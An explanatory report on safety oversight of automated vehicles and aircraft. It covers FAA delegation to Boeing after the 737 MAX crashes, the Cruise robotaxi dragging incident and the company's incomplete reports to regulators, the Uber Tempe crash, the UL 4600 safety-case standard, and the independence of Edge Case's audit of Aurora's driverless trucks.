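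More than 520 members took part. Of the authorised representatives (employees who act for the FAA) who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of being both Boeing's expert and the FAA's representative. The House Transportation Committee (2019) adds that 29% were concerned about consequences if they reported undue pressure. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, instead pointed out that 97% understood how to report it.

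The 39% measures perceived pressure and doesn't show how many people gave in and signed something they should not have. The unit also worked on other aircraft, so the figure is not specific to the MAX. There is no comparable figure for FAA engineers, who also have deadlines and managers. The result is still worrying, because the system depends on employees being willing to tell their employer no. The joint review team separately reported signs of undue pressure, and the FAA's interviews with unit members had led it to require corrective action.

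### The case for delegation

Without delegation, the FAA would have to hire well over a thousand specialists to match Boeing's unit. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them expertise they would otherwise lack. The joint review team concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved.

Most delegated findings also seem to have been sound. When the team wrote its report, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. The team had no concerns about how the MAX met the rules for flight in icing conditions or about its new electronically controlled spoilers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has published error rates for delegated and retained findings, but it suggests that routine technical findings are fairly safe to delegate.

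The crashes might also have happened if the FAA had kept the MCAS work. The four-second assumption came from the FAA's guidance, and an FAA engineer might have accepted it too. The review team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for updated versions of existing aircraft, which requires re-examining whatever a change affects. MCAS did not affect the angle-of-attack sensors, so the rule did not require anyone to re-examine them, even though MCAS now depended on them. The team still believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. That seems right, since someone outside the project would have had more reason to ask what happens when a sensor fails.

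### The 2020 act and the 2024 expert panel

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA may no longer delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. This requirement directly addresses the MCAS failure, but it depends on the FAA having staff who can judge such assumptions. In 2019, the agency had very few human factors experts working on certification.

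Other provisions require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve individual members of an ODA unit and assign them FAA advisers they can contact directly. Supervisors who interfere with the members' work face penalties. The act also required manufacturers to adopt an SMS, which airlines already had.

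One provision barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for prioritising alerts, which would have affected two further versions of the MAX. Congress lifted the deadline that month, two years after setting it, on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. Using the same alerting system in all versions has safety benefits, but the exemption left the MAX without the kind of help in prioritising alerts that the NTSB had recommended.

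The act also set up an expert panel on delegation, which reported in February 2024, more than three years after the act passed, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel still saw a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's SMS documents followed the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but the procedures were complicated and kept changing, and many employees did not understand them. Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to give managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but they could still retaliate, for example through pay decisions.

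### Boeing's delegation in 2025 and 2026

According to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA in May 2022 for three years instead of the usual five to make sure Boeing made improvements. In May 2025 the FAA renewed it for another three years after seeing "improvements in most areas", according to Air Freight News' *US FAA extends program allowing Boeing to conduct agency tasks like inspections*.

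Each finished aircraft also needs a certificate before delivery. The FAA took over issuing these certificates from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, after production problems. From 29 September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months the two produced comparable findings on production quality, and the FAA returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

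Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing inspectors was a sensible experiment, because both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines at about the same time. But Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing them, and the agency's announcement gave no figures. The comparison also covered only whether each aircraft matched its approved design, so the Lion Air and Ethiopian aircraft could both have passed with MCAS working as Boeing had designed it.

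## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

Boeing expected too much of its pilots, but they were on board and could try to counteract the software. The Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 had nobody inside. It stopped, then moved off with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, which had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. Cruise needed a permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulated the safety of driverless cars in the state, and another from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge fares. City officials had no power over robotaxis, although the city's emergency crews had complained dozens of times about the cars blocking roads. In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise expand. A week later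 a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on an emergency call, and the DMV limited the size of the company's fleet.

After the October crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with much of Exponent's blacked out. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who originated the UL 4600 standard, merged their timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

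### The crash

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
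| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in front of the Nissan | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
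| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, with a rear tyre on her legs | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driving the robotaxi would probably have hit the pedestrian too, because people need at least 1.1 seconds to react and about as long to brake. The software reacted in about half a second, which was still too slow. Exponent calculated that braking the moment she landed would have narrowly avoided hitting her.

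The robotaxi also had earlier chances to slow down. Almost five seconds before impact, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, and did not consider that they might hit each other. Exponent suggests that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the robotaxi had another two seconds to brake after that collision.

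Koopman criticises the robotaxi for accelerating the whole time the pedestrian was crossing its lane, even though California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. If the robotaxi had held 13.5 mph once she left its lane, it would have been about 43 feet from the point of impact when she landed, twice the actual distance, and could have stopped in time even with the same half-second delay. Cruise's design therefore contributed to the second collision, although the Nissan's driver caused the first.

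### Why the robotaxi pulled over

The robotaxi's collision detection system used an object's last tracked position to infer which part of the car had been hit. When the system last tracked the pedestrian, she was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

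Cruise had programmed a different response for each kind of collision. After a frontal impact like this one, the robotaxi should have made an emergency stop. But it detected a side impact, after which it was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on to find another place to stop. It might have gone as far as 100 feet if the trapped pedestrian had not made a wheel spin. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault. As with MCAS, the software responded as designed to a wrong reading.

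Engineers call the aim of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over makes sense after a sensor failure, when the main danger is that another vehicle will hit the stationary car, but after a collision with a person, the main danger may be the car's own movement. Koopman notes that the definition does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Cruise's reasons for the rule are not public, but he suspects that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic played a part.

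A driver who hits someone and then cannot see them knows they may be under the car. Exponent concluded that an alert human would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but once tracking failed, its software no longer accounted for her being nearby. A side camera showed her legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified them as part of a person.

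Better recognition alone might not have helped, because the software already treated any unidentified object the car hit as a possible pedestrian. Its error was about where the pedestrian was. A simpler rule would have covered this case: after hitting anything that might be a person, the car stays still until a human has checked.

Cruise had remote assistants in Arizona who could have checked. They connected to the robotaxi within five seconds, and one later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". But the robotaxi had asked for help without waiting for an answer, and had moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. A bystander called the emergency services about two minutes after the crash, and there is no sign that the assistants or anyone else at Cruise did.

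### Whether Cruise had considered the hazard

Cruise had a safety management system (SMS), which GM mentioned to investors in its annual report for 2022. It also had a five-level scale for malfunctions and a written plan for responding to incidents. Staff dropped the plan that night because, according to one of them, it was "too manually intensive".

Neither investigation examined whether Cruise's safety process worked, because both firms treated that as outside their scope. In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) writes that nobody outside the company knows whether Cruise had missed this risk or had identified and accepted it.

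Judging from the design, someone at Cruise had considered hitting a pedestrian head-on and decided that the car should then stay put. But the design did not protect against misidentifying the point of impact, an error that is most likely when a person is too close for the sensors to detect properly. As with the gas detectors that missed condensate, each part did its job, but the connection between them relied on an unexamined assumption. Cruise employees called the chain of events "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", which suggests that they had not analysed it. However, a person can end up under a car without another vehicle hitting them first.

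*CEDAR-42001* (2026) is a framework for auditing AI systems that control physical equipment. When its developers applied it to the public record of the crash, they could not answer 108 of its 159 questions, even though investigators had already published two long reports. This suggests that outsiders know little about what happened at Cruise. The developers scored 50 of the other 51 questions as failures, but this is weak evidence about Cruise's processes because the record consists mostly of things that went wrong.

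On 3 October, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record, and Cruise kept operating for another three weeks. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". By Cruise's count, it was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One such injury in that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million, so the record could not show that these injuries were acceptably rare. It also had little bearing on whether another car that ran someone over would respond as this one had.

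### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, an engineer posted in Cruise's crisis channel that the robotaxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before the first meetings with officials that morning. Cruise planned to show the officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or said on 3 October | When it got a fuller account |
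|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended at the impact, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a city politician |
| NHTSA | A video that failed before the dragging, then a written report that left it out | That afternoon, when Cruise uploaded the full video |
| DMV | The full video with glitches, according to most of the Cruise staff present; a video ending at the first stop, according to the DMV | 13 October, when Cruise uploaded the full video |
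| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October, when Cruise sent the full video |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, played several times | At the meeting, where they noticed the movement and asked about it |

Before meeting NHTSA, a Cruise lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". When the video failed during the meeting, nobody mentioned that movement. Interviewees told Quinn Emanuel that, after the DMV meeting, a colleague said Cruise had "dodged a bullet".

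NHTSA required a written description of events before, during and after each crash. A paralegal drafted the first report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director had to approve it. A week later, Cruise stated in the second report that there were no updates. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until early November, after GM pressed it to do so.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

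The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars could not respond safely in incidents involving pedestrians and that Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Cruise soon paused driverless operations nationwide, and on 2 November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that all 950 had the defect and dated the software from October 2021 to October 2023, so it may have been on the road for up to two years. Cruise stated that an update would have kept the robotaxi stationary.

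Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) recounts that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. In a report based on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its best evidence against intent was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which would have been odd if the company wanted to hide the dragging. But Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators.

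In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay $500,000, adopt a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors put the case on hold for three years.

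In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order, a binding settlement with the agency. The order was to run for two years, with an option for a third, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise had also found four earlier crash reports that needed more detail about what the automated driving system had done. It offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case. Cruise reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, several times the federal penalties combined.

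Both federal penalties were for Cruise's reports, not for the design of the pull-over. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, describes an "empty driver's seat" puzzle, in which ordinary negligence law is hard to apply because there is no driver to blame. San Francisco police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian for traffic violations, but the robotaxi had no driver to cite.

Cruise's new management wrote to regulators in January 2024 that it "deeply" regretted the company's failures. It promised to work in partnership with regulators and offered the CPUC more data on collisions. Quinn Emanuel recommended creating a dedicated regulatory team that reported to the chief executive, and having a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or chief safety officer approve every crash report. These changes would have been useful, but apart from the software fix, they were mostly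 about communication. The consent order went further by requiring Cruise to tell NHTSA how it assessed the safety of its operations, including the benchmarks and metrics it used.

NHTSA had little time to use that information. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion, and moved its remaining effort to driver assistance.

### Relying on the company's word

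California relied on Cruise to judge whether its own cars were ready. Under the state's rules until 2026, a manufacturer certified that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. After the crash, the DMV asked Cruise for its hazard analysis on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, proof that it had tested its changes, and an analysis of whether moving off after the first stop was an unreasonable risk. A British offshore operator has to provide equivalent evidence before it starts up.

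The state then relied on Cruise to report what had happened. On the night of the crash, police let the company take the robotaxi away instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. The DMV had a crash form with space for a written account, but Cruise concluded that the form applied only to cars under a testing permit. This robotaxi had a deployment permit, which allows a company to carry the public. Under Cruise's interpretation, a company had to explain less about a crash if the car was approved to carry the public than if it was still being tested.

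The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. If the video had also failed at the meeting with city officials, the DMV might have taken longer to find out. Police can question the driver after an ordinary crash, but in this case Cruise was both the operator under investigation and the main witness, and it held nearly all the recordings.

A rule requiring companies to hand over complete recordings within a day would reduce that dependence. NHTSA's staff missed the dragging in the meeting on 3 October, and Cruise's written report that afternoon did not mention it. The staff discovered it by watching the full video and opened an investigation within two weeks.

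## UL 4600 and the audit of Aurora's driverless trucks

Five years before the Cruise crash, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Although a trained operator was supposed to be supervising the car, the crash influenced how companies argue that driverless vehicles are safe. Uber later published a framework for its safety cases, and in 2020 the standards body Underwriters Laboratories issued UL 4600, a standard for such cases. The trucking company Aurora later took over Uber's framework, and in 2026 it hired a consultancy to review its safety case.

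### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo approached a pedestrian at 44 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car had ample time to stop. Over the next four seconds, it classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

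The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, to avoid braking violently for false alarms. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Braking at the software's limit of 0.71 g as soon as it detected the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. However, Uber also limited how suddenly the braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would still have been 30 mph or more.

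Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The division trained operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, but its software did not account for them.

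Uber had also removed two safeguards: the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which it switched off to avoid possible radar interference, and the second crew member, whom it dropped about five months before the crash. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had reason to know that operators did not always watch the road. A safety case would have had to explain what would protect a pedestrian if the software and the operator both failed.

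The NTSB recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system (SMS), which the company expected to take four to five years. It also wanted NHTSA to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which the agency would then evaluate. The assessments were still voluntary when Aurora published its own in 2025.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators per car, the Volvo's emergency braking switched on, and a top speed of 25 mph. It later published its safety case framework after the consultancy Edge Case Research reviewed it, according to *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024). Wagner and Carlan, who both work for Edge Case, describe Uber as the first organisation to use a safety case for self-driving cars. Aurora bought Uber's self-driving division in 2021 and adopted the framework.

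### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is a voluntary standard whose third edition came out in 2023. It lists subjects that a safety case should address, such as unusual behaviour by pedestrians, dirty sensors, maintenance and the company's safety culture. Wagner and Carlan compare the items to the question "Have you considered this?" The standard sets no minimum sensor range or test mileage, and no maximum crash rate.

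The items have four grades. A developer must address every mandatory item, and every required item unless it does not fit the vehicle. The developer may leave out a highly recommended item if they give a reason. Recommended items are suggestions.

A list like this is useful because people who assess a system they built tend to overlook the hazards they missed while designing it. A prompt about people crossing outside crosswalks would have made Uber's engineers deal with them or explain why not. But the standard gives less protection against a poor answer, because the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could both follow UL 4600 with very different limits on risk.

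UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) tied to the claims in the safety case. An SPI that goes over its limit shows which claim may be false, whereas an airline's indicator for unstable approaches shows only that something may be wrong at an airport. Wagner and Carlan write that a company collects evidence mostly before an assessment, to support a claim, and uses SPIs to find out whether the claim might be wrong. They recommend both lagging SPIs, which count harm and near misses, and leading SPIs, which count problems that could cause harm later.

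### One claim, worked through

An invented company runs driverless trucks at 65 mph on highways, and they cover 10 million miles a year at night. Its safety case contains these claims:

- Top claim: At night, the trucks hit a pedestrian no more than once in 100 million miles.
  - Claim A: A pedestrian is in a truck's path no more than once in 2 million miles.
  - Claim B: In at least 49 cases out of 50, the truck recognises a pedestrian from at least 600 feet away.

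If the truck avoids everyone it recognises in time and hits everyone else, the two limits together give one collision per 100 million miles (2 million × 50).

The 600 feet is the truck's stopping distance plus a margin for wet roads. At 65 mph, the truck travels 48 feet during a half-second delay and another 378 feet while braking at 12 feet per second squared, for a total of 426 feet.

To support claim B, the company makes 400 night runs on a test track with dummies in dark clothing, standing, crouching or lying down. The truck recognises a dummy too late in two of the runs. With 95% confidence, the rate of late recognition is therefore below about 1.6%, within the 2% that the claim allows.

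Collisions with pedestrians are the obvious lagging SPI, but the company should expect only one in ten years, which is too few to reveal much. It therefore adds a leading SPI, which measures how often its trucks recognise people too late. The trucks pass about 1,000 people a month at night, mostly beside broken-down vehicles on the shoulder. After each trip, software checks the recordings for how far away the truck was when it first recognised each person. The limit is 20 late recognitions per 1,000 people, the same 2% as in claim B.

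The company records 4, 7 and 5 late recognitions in the first three months. In the fourth month it opens a new route, and the number rises to 31. It stops night runs on that route until it understands why, following a rule it wrote before launch. Engineers find that 27 of the 31 people were standing beside vehicles with flashing amber lights, which are common on the new route and dazzle the cameras. None of the dummies on the test track had stood next to a flashing light, so the test results were accurate but did not cover this situation.

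The truck had recognised all 31 people from at least 300 feet away. At 50 mph it can stop in about 261 feet, so the company could resume night runs at that speed while it improves the software. The company would first have to check whether faster traffic might hit a slow truck from behind. It should then repeat the track tests with flashing lights and add the results to the safety case.

This SPI does not count people whom the software never recognises. To find them, the company would need staff to look through a random sample of night recordings.

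Wagner and Carlan suggest that a company may have to ground its fleet after a breach like this, and they acknowledge that it is hard to balance safety against keeping vehicles in service. That difficulty is a good reason to decide on the response beforehand. A limit on one specific claim would also have made it harder for Cruise's executives to justify running their fleet by citing its overall record.

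### How UL 4600 fits with the ISO standards

Three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover some of the same ground. The Tempe crash helps to show the differences.

| Standard | Main subject | Example from the Tempe car |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic components | A lidar sensor stops working (none did) |
| ISO 21448 | Poor performance when nothing is broken | The software takes a person with a bicycle for a vehicle |
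| ISO 5083 | Design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system | Tests include people crossing outside crosswalks |
| UL 4600 | The complete safety case, including the company's procedures | Supervisors check that operators watch the road |

ISO 26262 suits conventional cars, where a major concern is the failure of a part such as the electronic brake control. At Tempe the automated system reported no such failure, and Exponent found none in the Cruise robotaxi. Both cars responded badly to situations that their designers had not handled properly, a problem ISO 21448 addresses.

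Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how the company applies ISO 21448. Its engineers sort situations by whether they know about them and whether the truck can handle them safely. For example, they know the truck was not designed for icy roads, so Aurora does not drive it on them. Unknown dangers are harder to address, and Aurora gives the example of a developer who has never thought about trucks carrying wind turbine blades. Engineers look for such gaps by brainstorming, running simulations and driving, and then either improve the system or restrict where it operates.

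In *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) consider ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated vehicles and recommend also using UL 4600 and ISO 5083. Both UL 4600 and ISO 5083 deal with safety cases and monitoring after launch, but ISO 5083 concentrates more on design and testing. UL 4600 provides an overall framework and does not require companies to use any particular ISO standard.

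### Who has to assess the safety case

UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may be an employee of the developer. Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that this assessor mainly audits the safety case, checking whether it covers every subject it should and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. Experts on the development team carry out the substantive technical assessment.

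The people who built the system judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the independent assessor mostly checks that it exists. In the trucking example, an assessor could confirm that claim B had 400 test runs behind it and an SPI attached, without asking about flashing lights. The engineers who planned the tests would be expected to notice that gap.

This arrangement is practical because the development team understands the system best, and a small company may struggle to find an outsider who could assess it quickly. The standard also protects trade secrets. A developer need not publish its safety case or show it to another company, and the assessment report states how far the developer conformed to the standard without revealing what the safety case contains.

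The arrangement resembles the FAA's delegation to Boeing, except that UL 4600 gives regulators no role in the assessment. Much therefore depends on whether the company does more than the standard requires.

### Aurora's safety case

Aurora launched driverless freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025. Its safety case makes five main claims: that the truck drives well in normal conditions, fails safely, keeps improving, and copes with misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company is trustworthy. Aurora writes a separate safety case for each use. For driverless trucks, it dropped the claims about human operators' training and added claims about driving without an operator.

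Some design choices address problems seen in earlier crashes. After a collision, the truck stops and immobilises itself, which would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. Aurora had never recorded a person lying in the road during its public driving, so it collected examples on test tracks. If the truck breaks down on the shoulder, it flashes amber lights to warn approaching traffic.

Aurora also recreated, in simulation, fatal crashes involving heavy trucks on the Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It concluded that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes started by a vehicle the system could have been driving. This is reasonable evidence that the system avoids common human errors, although Aurora ran the simulations itself. The simulations provide little evidence about errors that only a machine would make, because records of human crashes do not contain them.

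Aurora assigns each claim in the safety case to one of its teams, which has to produce the evidence for it. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* divides the evidence into product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, which shows that people obtained those results with enough rigour and independence.

A Safety Review Board of senior leaders decides whether to launch. If the system fails a test, the board can order a fix or accept the risk. Any employee can report a danger that might justify grounding the fleet, and Aurora promises not to punish people for reporting. Chris Urmson, the chief executive, is the accountable executive. These arrangements replace some of what a truck driver contributes, including reporting dangers and refusing to drive, but everyone involved works for Aurora.

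Aurora names hard braking as one of its SPIs and says it investigates if the rate is higher than expected. It does not publish the expected rate or the rate at which it would stop the fleet, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the SPI is.

### Edge Case's review

In the first quarter of 2026, Aurora hired Edge Case (formerly Edge Case Research) to review its safety case. Aurora was already expanding its driverless network, so the review could not be a condition for launch. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company that Waymo also hired (Waymo, 2025), audited Aurora's safety management system in 2024.

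Edge Case announced the result on 25 June 2026. Neither company appears to have published the full report.

| | In the announcement | Missing from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Three months | Number of reviewers and hours |
| Scope | The structure of the whole safety case and a sample of its claims | Size of the sample and how Edge Case chose it |
| Benchmarks | NHTSA's safety elements, UL 4600, ISO 26262, industry best practices "and more" | How well Aurora did against each |
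| Conclusion | "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained" | Weaknesses, disagreements and required changes |

Edge Case had broad access to Aurora's staff and systems, and it picked the sample itself, so Aurora could not present only its best work. The three-month review was also long enough to examine some claims in depth.

The conclusion is narrower than it may sound, because a safety case can be well structured, follow industry practice and be up to date while one of its claims is wrong. The announcement goes further, mentioning the system's "readiness for America's highways" and stating that hard facts support Aurora's safety claims. Readers would need to see the sample and the evidence to know how much support these technical judgements have.

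Sampling matters because a single unsound claim can cause a disaster, as the assumption about pilots' reactions did on the 737 MAX. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims, 10 of them unsound, and the assessor examines 100 at random. The sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one unsound claim. If only one claim is unsound, the chance is 10%. In either case, the assessor still has to recognise that the claim is unsound.

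Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* reports that Edge Case examined a representative sample of the evidence. This is a good way to judge the general quality of a safety case, but it can easily miss the worst flaw. Auditors would be more likely to find that flaw if they started with the claims that would be most dangerous if false.

ISO 21448 is also missing from the benchmarks named in the announcement. Edge Case may have included it under "and more", and UL 4600 covers some of the same hazards. But ISO 21448 is the standard most relevant to the failures at Tempe and in San Francisco, so it would be useful to know whether Edge Case checked Aurora's work against it.

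### Conflicts of interest

Urmson sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this at the end of its announcement, and his profile on Aurora's website also mentions it. According to Edge Case, Urmson does not help select specific projects and does not review or influence its reports. Aurora told Trucknews the same.

That answer deals with direct interference, and there is no sign of any. But a company's board normally appoints its chief executive and oversees its strategy, so Edge Case's reviewers were assessing a company run by one of their own firm's directors. They would have known without being told that a harsh report could be awkward, which makes Edge Case's independence doubtful even though it is external to Aurora.

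Edge Case had also reviewed the Uber framework that Aurora adopted, and it draws on its experience of writing UL 4600, one of the standards it used as a benchmark. It might therefore have been less likely than a newcomer to notice a gap in either. British offshore rules forbid verifiers from examining anything they have been responsible for, although reviewing a framework differs from writing one.

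The field is small, so some overlap is hard to avoid. Torc (2025), another developer of driverless trucks, announced a "strategic collaboration" in which Edge Case assesses its safety case and helps align it with Edge Case's own published guidance. A firm that works for several developers can learn from all of them, but it also depends on the industry for future contracts.

A more general problem is that the client pays the reviewer. Offshore companies pay their verifiers too, but they must also satisfy a regulator. Aurora does not need a federal regulator to accept its safety case, so the hired reviewer matters more. A regulator or insurer could choose the assessor and bill the developer, which would make it harder for the developer to reward leniency.

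The board seat was easier to avoid than the other conflicts. Urmson could have given it up before the review, or Aurora could have chosen another assessor. The companies could still publish the report, including the problems Edge Case found and what Aurora did about them, with trade secrets removed. Readers would then have to rely less on Edge Case's independence.

### What a fuller technical assessment would include

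Edge Case co-founder Michael Wagner proposes a more demanding, three-stage review in *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026). Wagner notes that developers have put much more work into building safety cases than anyone has into methods for evaluating them. In this method, which Wagner has applied to several developers' safety cases, assessors first compare the argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, then judge the quality of the evidence separately.

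For the invented trucking company, the comparison might show that its argument about seeing pedestrians at night lacks a claim about glare that other developers include. Assessors reviewing the evidence would then ask which version of the software the company had tested, whether the dummies looked like people to every kind of sensor, and whether the test track resembled the trucks' routes. Either stage could reveal the problem with flashing lights before the trucks encountered it on the road.

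Comparing a developer's safety case with a reference cannot reveal a hazard that nobody in the industry has thought of. Wagner gives Edge Case's own template as one example of a reference, so any gap in it could be repeated in the safety case of every developer that Edge Case assesses. Wagner and Carlan invite outsiders to challenge the template's claims and evidence. An assessor could similarly have a separate team look for situations in which the claims in a developer's safety case are false.

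Torc says its outside assessor reviews the quality and adequacy of the evidence for every claim, not just a sample. This takes longer, and an assessor who has to examine everything may examine each item less carefully. A sensible compromise would be to check every claim that could lead to a death if it were false and to sample the rest.

Aurora's trucks were already running without drivers when Edge Case began work, so an assessor could also have compared the company's forecasts with what happened on the road. If Aurora had predicted a rate of hard braking or late recognition in its safety case, the assessor could have checked that rate against the fleet's records. Edge Case's announcement doesn't include any SPI results.

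## Waymo's safety case, its audits and the school bus violations

Aurora has published the outline of its safety case but few figures on its performance on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes both its method and its crash rates. The rates are very good, and outside researchers have reached similar results. But in the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses, and some kept doing so after Waymo installed a fix across its fleet.

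### How Waymo argues that its service is safe

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind Waymo's safety case. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive standards, which define unreasonable risk as risk that society's moral values make unacceptable in a given context. The claim allows some risk but sets no numerical limit. It covers the driving software and the rest of the ride-hailing service, including dispatch, roadside help and remote assistance.

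Waymo sorts hazards into three classes. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from everything else involved in running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car. For each class, Waymo sets acceptance criteria with measurable targets, which it uses to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

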